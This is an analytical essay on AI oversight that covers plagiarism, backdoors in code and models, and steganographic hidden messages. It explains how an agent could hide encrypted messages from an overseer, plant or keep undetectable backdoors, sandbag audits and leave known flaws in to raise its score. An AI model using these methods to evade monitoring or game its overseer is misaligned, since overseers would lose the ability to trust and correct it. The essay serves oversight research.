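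Yudkowsky's program shows a different weakness of testing. Its harmful behaviour may occur in every test, but B records only whether the program solves the cube. More tests of the same kind would never reveal the signals, because B would also have to measure radio emissions or memory use.

Saunders proposes to compensate for rare detection with severe punishment. If B detects forbidden behaviour with a small probability, it imposes a penalty inversely proportional to that probability, so that A expects to lose by doing anything it knows is forbidden. Suppose a backdoored program earns 0.9 if B doesn't catch it. If B runs a billion random tests to find a 64-bit trigger, the penalty would have to exceed about 17 billion to make A's expected reward negative.

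The arithmetic works, but A would have to understand the penalty without experiencing it, since training would almost never include a detection. An agent that is unsure of its own code also has reason to avoid difficult tasks, in case B finds a forbidden flaw that the agent didn't know about. Saunders describes the same problem in the library example, where an agent might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare to reduce the risk of accidental plagiarism. He adds that such an agent would prefer actions whose flaws, if any, are the hardest to detect, which is a bad habit to reward in a programmer.

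### Why the source code may not be enough

Reading the code avoids the problem of rare triggers, because the instructions that respond to a trigger are in the program whether or not they ever run. But B must understand how those instructions interact with the rest of the program. Two components may each be safe under their own assumptions but unsafe together, so B has to consider many interactions, while A can exploit one it knows about.

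B could give a low score to any program it does not fully understand. Christiano, discussing actions in general, replied that this would rule out actions that work well for reasons the overseer can't reconstruct. He also doubted that an overseer could separate the actions it understands from the rest, since every action has some consequences it understands and many it does not. The approach suits code better than most kinds of action, because B can insist on short functions and familiar methods. However, this prevents A from using a better method that B finds hard to follow.

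Even a perfect reading of the source code may not be enough if the computer runs different code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed this in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". His argument concerns compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions.

Thompson first imagined a compiler that detects when it is compiling the Unix login program and adds a second password known to the attacker. The login program's source remains clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would find the trick. He therefore added a second trick, in which the compiler also detects when it is compiling a compiler and inserts both tricks into the result. The attacker can then compile the altered source once, install the result, and restore the original source. From then on, the installed compiler inserts the tricks again whenever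 somebody uses it to build a new version of the compiler from clean source.

A reviewer could therefore read the complete source of both the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes untrusted code safe. The flaw still exists in the machine instructions, so his argument leaves open the possibility that B could detect it by examining those instead of the source.

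David A. Wheeler later developed diverse double-compiling, a test for this attack. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If everything is deterministic and the source matches the suspect compiler's binary, the final output should be bit-for-bit identical to that binary. A mismatch needs an explanation. The second compiler must not contain the same trick, but it can be slow and of poor quality.

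In the oversight problem, B can avoid Thompson's attack by translating A's source code with tools it trusts. Amplification makes that trust harder to justify. If an agent from an earlier round wrote B's compiler, a flaw that the agent's overseer missed may affect every program B reviews, including those written by honest agents.

XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include, was released with a backdoor in 2024. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had added it after contributing to the project for more than two years. Its main component was in files disguised as test data, and a step needed to activate it was in the release packages but not in the public source archive. On affected systems, the backdoor let the attacker run commands remotely, but only with a request signed by the attacker's private cryptographic key, so testers could not trigger it.

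Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. Because it had this side effect in ordinary use, he could find it without the key or a lucky test. His discovery suggests that an observant overseer can sometimes catch a backdoor, but it depended on the attacker being careless about speed.

### What a proof can settle

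Formal verification replaces testing with a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. The proof covers every possible input, so a program with a backdoor that violates the specification can't be verified, even if the backdoor's trigger is rare, and lengthening the trigger from 64 to 128 bits doesn't change this.

No general procedure can decide every such question about every program. B does not need one, because it can require A to supply a proof with the program and reject programs without one. Finding a proof may take a lot of work, but a small, reliable checker can verify each step. A can therefore show that a particular kind of flaw is absent, whereas the author of an original novel cannot show that nothing was copied by giving B any one book.

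The main difficulty is deciding what to prove. Suppose B asks for a program that sorts a list and requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification. B must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. If the program is proved to meet both conditions, no trigger can make it return a wrong list.

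The program could still do something else while sorting. A specification of inputs and outputs doesn't limit how long the program runs, which memory it touches, or whether running it produces radio signals. Yudkowsky's cube solver might come with a correct proof that it solves every cube, but the proof wouldn't rule out these side effects. B could extend the specification to exclude network access or restrict memory use, but only if it thought of those channels. B now has to look for a missing requirement instead of a hidden flaw, and A may know which requirement is missing.

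The verification of seL4, a small operating-system core, shows that formal verification is powerful but laborious. In 2009, Klein and colleagues reported a proof that about 8,700 lines of C code met a formal specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly, so Thompson's attack was still possible. Later work extended the proof to the machine instructions, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

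If A writes both the program and the specification, the proof may establish very little, so B should at least write or check the specification. An overseer smarter than A can do this well, because specifications are often much shorter than programs and B can study one at length. This advantage shrinks when the user's wishes are hard to state, as they are for most of the tasks that led Christiano to use an overseer's judgement.

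### Backdoors that resist any feasible inspection

In the examples so far, B has failed because of what it did not test, read or specify. Cryptography can hide a backdoor so well that no feasible examination would find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two such results in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They consider a customer who pays somebody else to train a classifier, such as one that decides whether to grant a loan. A dishonest trainer wants to be able to change the decision on any application by altering the application slightly.

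Their more general theorem concerns a customer who can query the model but not look inside. If secure digital signatures exist, which is equivalent to one-way functions existing, the trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester has more than a negligible chance of finding an input on which the original and altered versions differ.

The construction adds a signature check to the model. In a signature scheme, a private key produces signatures and a public key verifies them. The altered model contains only the public key. It behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case it reverses its decision. The trainer can hide a signature in small changes to the input, but a tester without the private key would have to forge one to trigger the reversal. Seeing some of the trainer's altered inputs would not help the tester create new ones. The XZ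 backdoor used the same principle.

Anyone who could read the altered model would see the signature check. The other theorem is more striking because it applies even to a customer who has the complete model and its training data. However, this stronger guarantee covers only particular kinds of model, chiefly those trained with random Fourier features. In this method, the trainer first picks many random waves over the space of possible inputs, then learns how to combine them into a decision.

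A dishonest trainer draws the waves from a slightly different distribution. A small step in one secret direction shifts every wave by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's decision. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish these waves from honest ones if the continuous learning with errors problem is hard. The problem is to detect a hidden, nearly periodic pattern in random-looking data. Cryptographers have good reason to think it is hard, because an efficient solution would also solve well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

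Greater intelligence would not help B here unless it let B break the cryptographic assumption. But the theorem does not show that ordinary programs can contain undetectable backdoors of this kind. Nor does the theorem about queries, because its guarantee holds only if B does not look inside the program. A secret pattern can be hidden among random features because the individual numbers have no meaning, whereas a reviewer of an ordinary program can ask what each part is for.

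The comparison is closer for ordinary programs that contain random-looking numbers, as some do. In 2006, the US standards agency NIST published a method for generating random numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG, which included two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed in 2007 that anyone who knew a number relating the points could predict the generator's future output from a small sample. Readers of the public standard could tell that someone might know this number, but not whether anyone did. B can respond by refusing unexplained constants and requiring A to derive any constants in a way that leaves no room for choice, such as from the digits of pi.

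Christiano returned to the subject with Hilton, Lecomte and Xu in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), which covers a much broader class of programs. In their model, an attacker receives a function and a random trigger, then changes the function's output on that trigger while leaving it the same on almost all other inputs. The defender sees the altered function and one input, and has to decide whether the input is the trigger. This is easier than finding the trigger, since the defender only has to recognise it.

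They prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, they also prove that no efficient defence exists for general programs of reasonable size. The negative result uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that an observer can't tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs of the same size that compute the same function. No practical version exists for large programs, and B could refuse a program that looks scrambled. The result rules out a defence that works for every program, but not one that works for clear, well-organised code.

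Researchers are also trying to find rare failures in neural networks without producing the inputs that cause them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes this aim at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's estimators would use a description of a computation, such as a network's weights, rather than samples of inputs and outputs, to estimate how often unacceptable behaviour occurs. The method would also have to handle real-world inputs, whose distribution is usually known only through examples. It addresses flaws in the agent more directly than flaws in the programs the agent writes.

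### How often reviewers find vulnerabilities

The theorems concern the worst case. Most code is neither scrambled nor built around a cryptographic secret, so it also matters how well reviewers find ordinary vulnerabilities. Human reviewers miss many of them. Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the average was between two and three. More experienced developers were not reliably better.

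In *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 150 developers code to review and asked some of them to focus on security. This instruction made them about eight times as likely to find the vulnerability, and adding a checklist brought no further improvement. Similarly, the specialists who traced copied research proposals had been told to look for copying. An overseer that scores programs for general quality may therefore miss flaws that it could recognise if told to look for them.

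An AI reviewer can read the same code many times, which is useful because it may miss a vulnerability on most readings. In a May 2025 experiment, security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of code 100 times. The code came from the part of Linux that shares files over a network and contained a vulnerability he had already found. The model found it in eight runs and reported no bug in 66, and most of its other reports were false alarms. When Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines, the model found the same vulnerability in only one of 100 runs, but it also found another that he had not known about.

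If the runs were independent, a reviewer with an 8 per cent chance of finding the flaw per run would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of finding it at least once in 100 runs. With a 1 per cent chance per run, this would fall to about 63 per cent. Amplification could provide these repeated runs by consulting many copies of an agent. B would then have to separate the correct reports from the false alarms, which is easier if each report explains how to exploit the flaw. The calculation does not apply to a flaw that every copy overlooks for the same reason. Heelan's test also involved one vulnerability and a model from early 2025, so its success rates are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

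A larger test was the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The organisers planted vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, and seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair them without human help. Together the systems found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities, which DARPA put at 86 per cent of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted. The percentage combines the results of all seven systems, so a single system would have missed more.

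These results favour the overseer more than the theorems do, especially since B is supposed to be more capable than the code's author. But DARPA's organisers planted flaws to test the contestants fairly and modelled them on the kinds that occur in real software. They were not trying to deceive a particular reviewer. An agent trained to earn B's approval may know much better which flaws B overlooks.

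## Messages hidden in ordinary output

Steganography is hiding a message in an output so that an onlooker cannot tell it is there. Encryption alone conceals a message's contents but not the fact that somebody sent it. A picture with a hidden message may still be a perfectly good picture, unlike a program with a backdoor, which is defective. The user objects to the communication itself.

### An outsider with a published key

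In a February 2016 appendix, Christiano described an attack of this kind, which he credits to a discussion with Jessica Taylor. It relies on public-key cryptography, in which the owner of two related keys publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt.

An outsider publishes a public key and promises to reward an agent that hides useful information in its public actions. The agent, A, uses the key to encrypt something the outsider would value and hides the result in an output it was going to produce anyway. The outsider collects A's public outputs, tries the private key on each, and finds the message. The two need no other contact. The overseer, B, sees only an ordinary piece of work, even if it has read the announcement and has the public key.

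Christiano called the attack "conceptually possible but outlandish". For it to work, somebody has to make the offer, A has to learn of it and believe it, and the reward has to be something A pursues. He still wanted a scheme that rules the attack out. The argument for adequate oversight was meant to cover any agent whose overseer is better informed, so even an unlikely exception shows that a premise is missing. A designer who dismisses this exception as far-fetched must then decide case by case which others to dismiss.

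### Cat pictures with random lowest-order bits

Taylor and colleagues gave a tidier version later that year. A must generate pictures of cats, and B must make sure A is not sending messages to a third party, C. A and B both know C's public key but not C's private key. Taylor and colleagues consider this example less plausible than the copied novel, but include it because it makes the difficulty especially clear.

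The message goes into the lowest-order bits of a picture. A typical digital picture stores each point as three eight-bit numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Changing the last bit turns 200 into 201, a difference nobody can see. In the example, an agent doing its job honestly would fill these bits at random.

A 512 by 512 pixel image with three color values per pixel has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 lowest-order bits, or 98,304 bytes. That is enough for about 16,000 English words at six bytes a word, or 3,072 cryptographic keys of 256 bits each.

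The user wants cat pictures without hidden messages, but B can't tell which pictures contain them. As jessicat points out, B therefore has to score pictures with and without messages the same way.

### Why a smarter overseer gains nothing

In public-key steganography, as von Ahn and Hopper, in *Public-Key Steganography*, define it, two parties who have never met or shared a secret can exchange hidden messages over a public channel, and an observer cannot detect that they are doing so. "Cannot detect" has an exact meaning here. Suppose that B examines an output and announces either "message" or "clean". B's advantage is the difference between how often it says "message" when there is one and how often it says so when there is none:

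advantage = | P("message" given a message) − P("message" given a clean output) |.

An observer who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every feasible computation has a negligible advantage in telling them apart. An advantage is negligible if, as the key length k grows, it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k² and every other fixed power of 1/k.

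Ordinary encryption is guaranteed only to hide a message's content, so its output might still be recognisable as encrypted text. Von Ahn and Hopper therefore need encryption whose output is computationally indistinguishable from random bits, and they show how to build it from standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the existence of functions that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. The argument against B uses such a scheme.

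1. A encrypts its message with C's public key. By assumption, no feasible computation can tell the resulting string from random bits.
2. A makes a cat picture and writes the string into the lowest-order bits. A clean picture would have random bits in those places and could be identical everywhere else.
3. Suppose that B has a feasible test that tells the two kinds of picture apart with an advantage of 0.1.
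4. Someone who wants to attack the encryption can take a string of unknown origin, write it into a cat picture and run B's test. The verdict on the picture is also a verdict on the string, with the same advantage of 0.1.
5. This contradicts the assumption in step 1, so B has no such test.

The argument does not depend on how the test works, so it also applies to tests that nobody has thought of yet. It still holds if B knows the public key and A's method, because the security definition assumes the observer knows both.

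The same reasoning limits what B can do with scores. B can turn any score between 0 and 1 into a test by announcing "clean" with a probability equal to the score. The average scores for clean pictures and for pictures with messages can therefore differ by at most the best feasible advantage. If that advantage is 2^-80, the averages differ by less than 10^-24, which is too small for any training process to detect.

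The secrecy of the hidden message depends on the hardness assumption. Von Ahn and Hopper note that public-key steganography is impossible against an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out the private key from the public one. Nobody has proved that real encryption schemes are hard to break, and a sufficiently capable overseer might break one. But there is no particular reason to expect an overseer that is merely smarter than its agent to succeed where generations of cryptographers have failed. A does not have to be clever, since it can follow a published procedure. Its main risk is following the procedure badly, which could leave a pattern for B to find.

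A could easily prove that a picture contains a message by revealing the message and the random numbers it used for the encryption. B could then repeat the encryption and compare the result with the picture. It is harder for A to prove that a picture contains no message. A comment on jessicat's page says that, in this example, there is no short proof that an output is good, only a proof that it is bad. B can reward A for revealing a message, but if A reveals nothing, B learns little about whether the picture contains one.

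### From the prisoners' problem to a proof

The scientific study of steganography began with a story that Gustavus Simmons told in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through a warden who reads every message. If the warden sees anything suspicious, the prisoners lose their chance. In the terms used here, the warden is B, the prisoner who writes is A, and the prisoner who reads is C.

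In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons explains that a sender can hide a secret in some of the extra bits that prove who sent a message, leaving the rest to authenticate it. With 20 such bits, a forger has about one chance in a million of guessing correctly. If the sender uses 12 of them for a secret, the forger's chance rises to one in 256, but the visible message is unaffected. Simmons had also shown that, under reasonable conditions, detecting such a channel could be made as hard as breaking the underlying cryptographic algorithm.

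That result concerned one kind of channel. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats detection in general as a statistical test between two hypotheses: the output came from the distribution of innocent outputs, P, or from the distribution of outputs with messages, Q. He measures how far apart they are by relative entropy:

D(P‖Q) = sum over all outputs y of P(y) × log₂ [ P(y) / Q(y) ].

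If the distributions are identical, D is 0 and no test can do better than guessing, whatever its computing power. A small D still limits every test. A test that never flags an innocent sender must miss at least a fraction 2^-D of the hidden messages, which is about 99.3 per cent when D = 0.01.

That protection weakens as A sends more messages, because the relative entropies of independent outputs add up. After 100 outputs, the total is 1, and B may be able to catch A half the time without ever accusing an innocent sender. After 1,000 outputs, the bound guarantees A only a 1 in 1,024 chance of going undetected.

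Small departures from the innocent distribution also matter in large pictures. Suppose that in honest pictures each lowest-order bit is 1 with probability 0.51, independently of the others, and that A replaces these bits with an encrypted string in which ones and zeros are equally common. The relative entropy is about 0.0003 per bit, but about 227 for the whole picture. B can detect the change by counting the ones, because it would expect about 401,000 in an honest picture and about 393,000 in one with a message, and chance would rarely move either total by more than 1,500. An agent that hides messages in this way has to know what innocent pictures look like, and MIRI's assumption that the honest bits are uniformly random makes the agent's task easy.

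Cachin's measure is too strict for public keys, since a computationally unlimited observer could always detect a message. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) replaced it with a definition that limits the observer to feasible computation. The warden may draw as many innocent outputs as it has time for. It then gets access to a source that either hides messages or produces innocent outputs, and it may choose the messages to be hidden. The scheme is secure if the warden can guess which source it has only negligibly better than chance.

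They also proved that a simple procedure meets this definition in any channel with enough variety, provided that one-way functions exist. The sender and receiver share a secret key that selects a function. This function assigns 0 or 1 to each possible output, and the assignments look random to anyone without the key. To send a 1, the sender draws innocent outputs until the function assigns 1 to one of them, then sends that output. This takes about two draws if the outputs are varied. The receiver applies the same function to the output to read the bit.

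An innocent sender might have produced any of this procedure's outputs. If the function were truly random, the outputs would follow exactly the innocent distribution, so a warden who could detect the messages could also tell the function from a random one. One-way functions make it possible to construct functions that no feasible computation can tell from random ones. The 2009 journal version by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, also called *Provably Secure Steganography*, shows that one-way functions and a sender that can draw samples from the channel are both necessary and sufficient for secure steganography.

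The procedure works with sentences, as long as the sender can produce several natural ones for the same occasion. Unlike the cat-picture example, it does not require random-looking bits in the output. The 2002 proof assumes that the sender can draw independent samples and start again from the same point, and Hopper and colleagues warn that a human sender may be unable to do this. A language model can do it easily because it generates text by sampling.

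### Room, a receiver and a reason

The attack requires an output that can vary. Hopper and colleagues measure this variability by minimum entropy, which is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the most likely output. An honest agent that has to say whether 8,633 is prime will always say no, so p is 1 and the minimum entropy is 0. A cannot hide anything in its choice of answer without giving a wrong one. For the lowest-order bits of the cat picture, the minimum entropy is the full 786,432 bits.

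Some tasks leave more room for hidden messages than they appear to. In the journal version, an "output" can be an action, the colour of a pixel, or an extra half-second pause between the words of a speech. Even an agent whose only acceptable answer is "no" may be able to choose when to give it, so B would have to control the timing as well as the text.

A hidden message also requires a receiver who sees the output and can decode it. In Christiano's appendix, the receiver is anyone who can read A's public work and has published a key. It could also be another copy of A, as when copies work together in amplification. Identical copies don't need a public key because each could derive the same secret from what they share, although anyone who understood the agent's weights could derive it too.

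Finally, A needs a reason to send the message. If it cares only about B's score for the present output, it gains nothing by adding one. Training neither encourages nor discourages hidden messages, because pictures with and without them receive the same average score, so a small incentive from elsewhere can be enough to make A hide one. If hiding a message is as bad for A as losing 0.001 in score and the outsider's promise is worth 0.002 to it, A will hide the message. The outsider has to offer something A values, such as help that will improve its scores on later tasks. Such help wouldn't influence an agent that cares only about its present score.

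### Taking away the random bits

Jessicat considers a remedy specific to this example, in which B gives A an incentive to produce its output in a provably random way. For the lowest-order bits, B doesn't need A's cooperation, because it can overwrite all 786,432 of them with random numbers after A hands in the picture. The picture looks the same, and any message in those bits is gone, however good the encryption was. B doesn't have to detect a message, because A no longer chooses the final bits.

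A can respond by moving the message to the second-lowest bits, which hide it nearly as well because they change a colour by only 2 out of 255. B can overwrite these too, but overwriting each further layer of bits makes the picture noisier. Even then, A decides what the picture shows. If it makes 1,024 acceptable pictures and submits one of them, its choice can convey ten bits through the angle of the cat's head or the pattern of its fur. To remove that freedom, B would have to give A a random number for each task and confirm that A's honest procedure turns this number into the submitted picture. B would then have to know the procedure and check that A followed it, which takes much more than looking at the output.

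Overwriting is harmless only where the user doesn't care about the difference, and few choices in a text matter as little as the last bit of a colour. Still, "begin" and "start" are often interchangeable, and a document with 256 such choices could carry a 256-bit key. B could have another program paraphrase everything A writes. Wartime postal censors did much the same, and according to Hopper and colleagues they sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random. In one anecdote, a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply asked, "is father dead or deceased?" The change disrupted the code but left the correspondents free to try again.

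Paraphrasing a text may not remove a message that A has put into its substance. Hopper and colleagues gave a scheme for hiding messages that survives a warden who alters the text, if the warden can make only limited changes. B is limited in this way whenever it has to preserve what makes the text useful. Suppose A writes a research plan with 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as which of two experiments to run first. In 15 of them both options are equally good, and in the other five A has chosen the better one. If B decides all 20 by tossing coins, it destroys any message but has only one chance in 32 of keeping all five good decisions. If B tosses coins for only the 15, the plan is as good as before.

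To do this, B must know which decisions are free. If B is smarter than A, it will often know, and when it doesn't, it can ask A to justify the decision. But A may have learned while working that one option is better, or that two are equally good, in which case B lacks the information it needs. If A claims that a free decision was important, it can still use that decision to hide a bit. Jessicat therefore doubts that the remedy generalises to problems that differ much from the cat pictures.

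It is also not enough for B to supply the random numbers that a language model uses to pick its words, because the model still assigns the probabilities. If it gives "begin" a probability of 1, it will output "begin" whatever random number B supplies.

### Measuring what a message lets its reader do

Cryptographic definitions of steganography compare an output with innocent ones. Nobody has a reliable collection of innocent examples of the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, because assembling one would require already knowing which examples contain hidden content. Normal reasoning also varies widely between models. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a definition based on what a text enables its readers to do.

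They compare two readers. The Receiver is the agent that may know the code, and the Sentinel is a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't. An auditor sets both of them a task and measures how well they do with and without the text. A reader's gain is its best achievable performance with the text minus its best achievable performance without it. The "steganographic gap" is the Receiver's gain minus the Sentinel's gain, and dividing it by the Receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

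normalised gap = 1 − (Sentinel's gain / Receiver's gain).

Suppose both readers answer half the questions correctly without the text. With it, the Receiver answers 90 per cent correctly and the Sentinel 60 per cent. The Receiver gains 40 percentage points and the Sentinel 10, a gap of 30 points. Dividing this by the Receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the text's usefulness to the Receiver is unavailable to the Sentinel. Even if the text were statistically identical to innocent text, this difference in performance could reveal that it contains a hidden message.

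Anwar and colleagues had to create hidden reasoning to test the measure. In the simplest test, the Receiver read a plain solution to a problem, while the Sentinel read a copy with some of the words scrambled by a simple letter-substitution cipher. With the same model in both roles, the normalised gap rose from 0 when no words were scrambled to 1 when all of them were. This result confirms that the measure responds to a known difference in access, but the Receiver did not have to decode anything.

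In another test, they trained models to track a series of coin flips in code words. One model used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another could also use "East" and "West". Against a Sentinel with no training in code words, the four-word model had a normalised gap of 0.92 and the two-word model had a gap of 0.70. When the two-word model acted as Sentinel for the four-word model, the gap was only 0.29, even though it faced two unfamiliar words, as the untrained Sentinel had with the two-word model. The strength of a code therefore depends on how much its reader can work out, which the number of unfamiliar words does not measure. Sentinels also did better when they had more time to analyse the text.

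In a third test, which is closer to the problem of concealed vulnerabilities, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write enciphered reasoning while it solved programming problems and inserted a backdoor with a secret trigger. The auditor had to recover the trigger from the reasoning. The gap grew as the training examples increased from 2,000 to 6,000, and it was smaller when the Sentinel was another version of GPT-4.1 than when it was a GPT-5 model. They suggest that the Sentinel's model made a difference because models from the same family may share some ability to read one another's codes, or because the newer models' stricter safeguards interfered.

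The measure can also be zero when a text does contain a code. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide them from its own summaries. The data were biased against English applicants, and the training penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to write negative summaries for English applicants and positive ones for Welsh applicants, which let it predict about 90 per cent of the decisions. An untrained model could read the tone equally well, and both reached 88 per cent in the audit. The gap was therefore not positive, so the tone does not count as steganography by this definition. An overseer might still object to it, but could notice it by paying attention to tone.

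No outsider offered this model a reward. The model wrote the summary and then used it, so a code it could both write and read improved its score. Farquhar and colleagues, whose 2025 experiment inspired the test, found that much longer training replaced the public code with a private one that an untrained model read less well. When an agent reads its own earlier output, training can therefore give it a reason to send itself coded messages, even without the outsider in Christiano's example.

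The measure applies only when the auditor can show the text to the Receiver and observe what the Receiver does. This is possible when the Receiver is a model under the auditor's control, but not when it is an outsider with a private key. In MIRI's example, B cannot ask C to take part in the audit, so B cannot use the new definition to detect the messages in the cat pictures.

The normalised gap can also be misleading in the 2016 setting, where B is smarter than A. A very capable Sentinel may hardly benefit from a text because it already knows the answers. If it improves only from 95 to 97 per cent on a readable solution while A improves from 50 to 90, the normalised gap is 0.95, although nothing is hidden. Anwar and colleagues saw the reverse with a weak Sentinel, which gained more from readable text than the Receiver did, so the gap was negative. B should therefore choose a Sentinel about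 as capable as A and use its own greater intelligence to design the audit.

Choosing the task may be the hardest part of the audit. In one test, the cipher left numbers unchanged, so the Sentinel could still solve mathematical problems from the text and the gap was close to zero. The gap was large for the same text when the task was to detect remarks about being evaluated, because those remarks were in words. An auditor who asks only about the answers would miss the remarks. A model can also perform badly on purpose when it suspects an audit, or wait until the audit has ended to act on a message. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and recommend using a range of tasks and several Sentinels.

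Studies from 2025 and early 2026 suggest that language models have some of the skills that steganography requires but struggle to combine them. According to a summary by Anwar and colleagues, models can reason in simple codes when instructed to, but do worse as the task becomes more complex, and some advanced models use strange language in their reasoning that may or may not be a code. *NEST* (2026), an evaluation of leading models on five kinds of reasoning task, found that they could encode a result they had calculated but could not hide their reasoning while carrying it out. It concludes that models do not yet need monitoring for steganographic reasoning in response to prompts, but recommends continued testing because newer generations encode better. Such tests may underestimate what a model could learn through training. They also measure a harder skill than hiding a message in the cat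 pictures requires, since an agent that can run ordinary software could use a standard program for the encryption.

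## What separates the three cases

Taylor and colleagues treat plagiarism and hidden messages as examples of a system departing from its intended behaviour in a way that is hard to detect. A concealed vulnerability is another example. But the overseer, B, lacks different knowledge in each case, and the agent, A, has different reasons for exploiting what B doesn't know.

| | Plagiarism | Backdoor in a program | Hidden message |
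|---|---|---|---|
| What B does not know | How the text relates to an earlier work | What the program does on an input nobody has tried | What a key-holder can read in the output |
| The witness, and how B checks it | The source; B compares the two texts | The trigger; B runs the program on it | The message and A's random numbers; B repeats the encryption |
| What more intelligence or speed gives B | A lot, because B can search more works and choose better where to look | A lot if B can read the code, little if it can only test the program | Almost nothing, unless B can break the encryption |
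| Whether A needs a motive beyond its score | No | Yes to plant a flaw, no to leave one in | Usually |
| Who suffers, and when | The user and the earlier author, once the copy passes as original | The program's users, if somebody supplies the trigger | Anyone the receiver can hurt, once it acts on the message |

### Flaws in the output and flaws in its history

A backdoor is a defect of the program, whoever wrote it. If a program lets in an attacker who sends the right number, an identical program on an identical machine does too. The true value U(x, y) depends on the task x and the output y, and here y is the program, which contains the whole flaw. B therefore has all the information it needs to find the backdoor, though it may be unable to work out what the program does.

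A user may object to plagiarism for either of two reasons. One is that the user wants novelty and the text resembles an earlier one. U(x, y) can express this objection if the existing literature counts as part of the task. Whether a proof submitted by A is new depends on whether anyone has already published it, so evaluating U requires information about which works already exist.

A user who objects to the act of copying is objecting to what A did. Suppose two agents receive the same task and submit the same paragraph, but one wrote it and the other copied it. U(x, y) depends only on the task and the output, so it gives both agents the same value. To value them differently, the user needs a third variable, as in U(x, y, h), where h is the history of the output.

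Dendron's *27*, a short reader's note on the essay "What Colour Are Your Bits?", describes the same distinction. In the essay's vocabulary, identical bits can have different colours, which are properties that the bits themselves do not capture. For example, a list of numbers from a random process may match a list that somebody chose deliberately, in which case the two differ only in where they came from.

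In Christiano's oracle model, outputs are judged by what they resemble, regardless of how the agent produced them. An honest agent that searches by trial and error will submit one of the forbidden outputs up to about once in 1,024 times, and its work will be worth 0 even though it took no shortcut. This definition suits a user who wants novelty, but not one who would accept a coincidental match.

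The two complaints also differ in what B needs to settle them. Resemblance is a logical fact about the text and the library, so B could establish it with enough computation. To establish whether A had read the earlier work, B needs evidence about A, which no amount of computation on the text and the library can provide. The argument for adequate oversight still holds when U depends on history, since the law of iterated expectations applies to any quantity. But it assumes that B has all of A's information, including h, which an output-only overseer lacks.

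Hidden messages are harder to classify. Jessicat gives a high value to cat pictures that contain no steganographic messages, as if a message were part of the picture. But a message does harm only if someone receives and reads it. If the picture never leaves B's computer, or if the outsider, C, has lost its private key, the picture does no damage. U(x, y) can account for this only by averaging over what may happen to the picture later, including who might read it.

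Some backdoors also depend on a key-holder. If the trigger is a digital signature, only someone with the private key can produce it. Once that person destroys every copy of the key, nobody can feasibly trigger the backdoor, and the program is as safe in practice as a clean one, even though the defect is still in the code. The two lines that an intruder added to Linux in 2003 needed no key, so anyone who understood them could have used them.

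### What a witness establishes

A witness proves more in some cases than in others. Finding the source of a copied novel proves that the novel is not new, but is only evidence of copying. Finding a trigger proves that a program misbehaves, but not that anyone intended it to.

The witness for a hidden message does show something about where the bits in the picture came from. If A produces a message and random numbers that encrypt to exactly those bits, A almost certainly made the bits that way, because finding a match for bits from another source would require breaking the encryption.

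An honest agent cannot always prove its innocence. According to a comment on jessicat's page, good outputs have short proofs in two of the examples. In the Sudoku example, A can reveal the full solution, and in the example where the user wants strings made from an input beginning with 111, A can reveal the input. Jessicat also reverses the second example, so that the user wants strings that do not come from any short input of this kind, and A is supposed to pick a string at random. A dishonest agent could prove its guilt by revealing the input it used, but an honest agent has no input it could reveal to prove its innocence.

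Plagiarism and hidden messages resemble the reversed example, since a short proof exists only for the bad outputs. Code is easier for an honest agent, because a formal proof can show that a program is free of any flaw its specification rules out. The commenter expects realistic cases to have many arguments on both sides, and asks how an overseer can get an agent to reveal the arguments against its own work.

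### What the agent gains and who is harmed

Copying raises A's score directly, so an agent that cares only about its score will copy if it expects not to be caught.

Planting a backdoor takes some effort, carries some risk of detection and does not raise A's score, so A needs another reason to do it, such as later access to the user's computer. But A needs no such reason to leave in a flaw it has noticed. Suppose B finds the flaw one time in 50, and the program scores 0 if B finds it and 0.90 if B misses it. Its expected score is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882. If repairing the flaw makes the program slower and reduces its score to 0.87, A will leave the flaw in. Training on scores can therefore produce programs with vulnerabilities that A knows about, even if A has no hostile aim.

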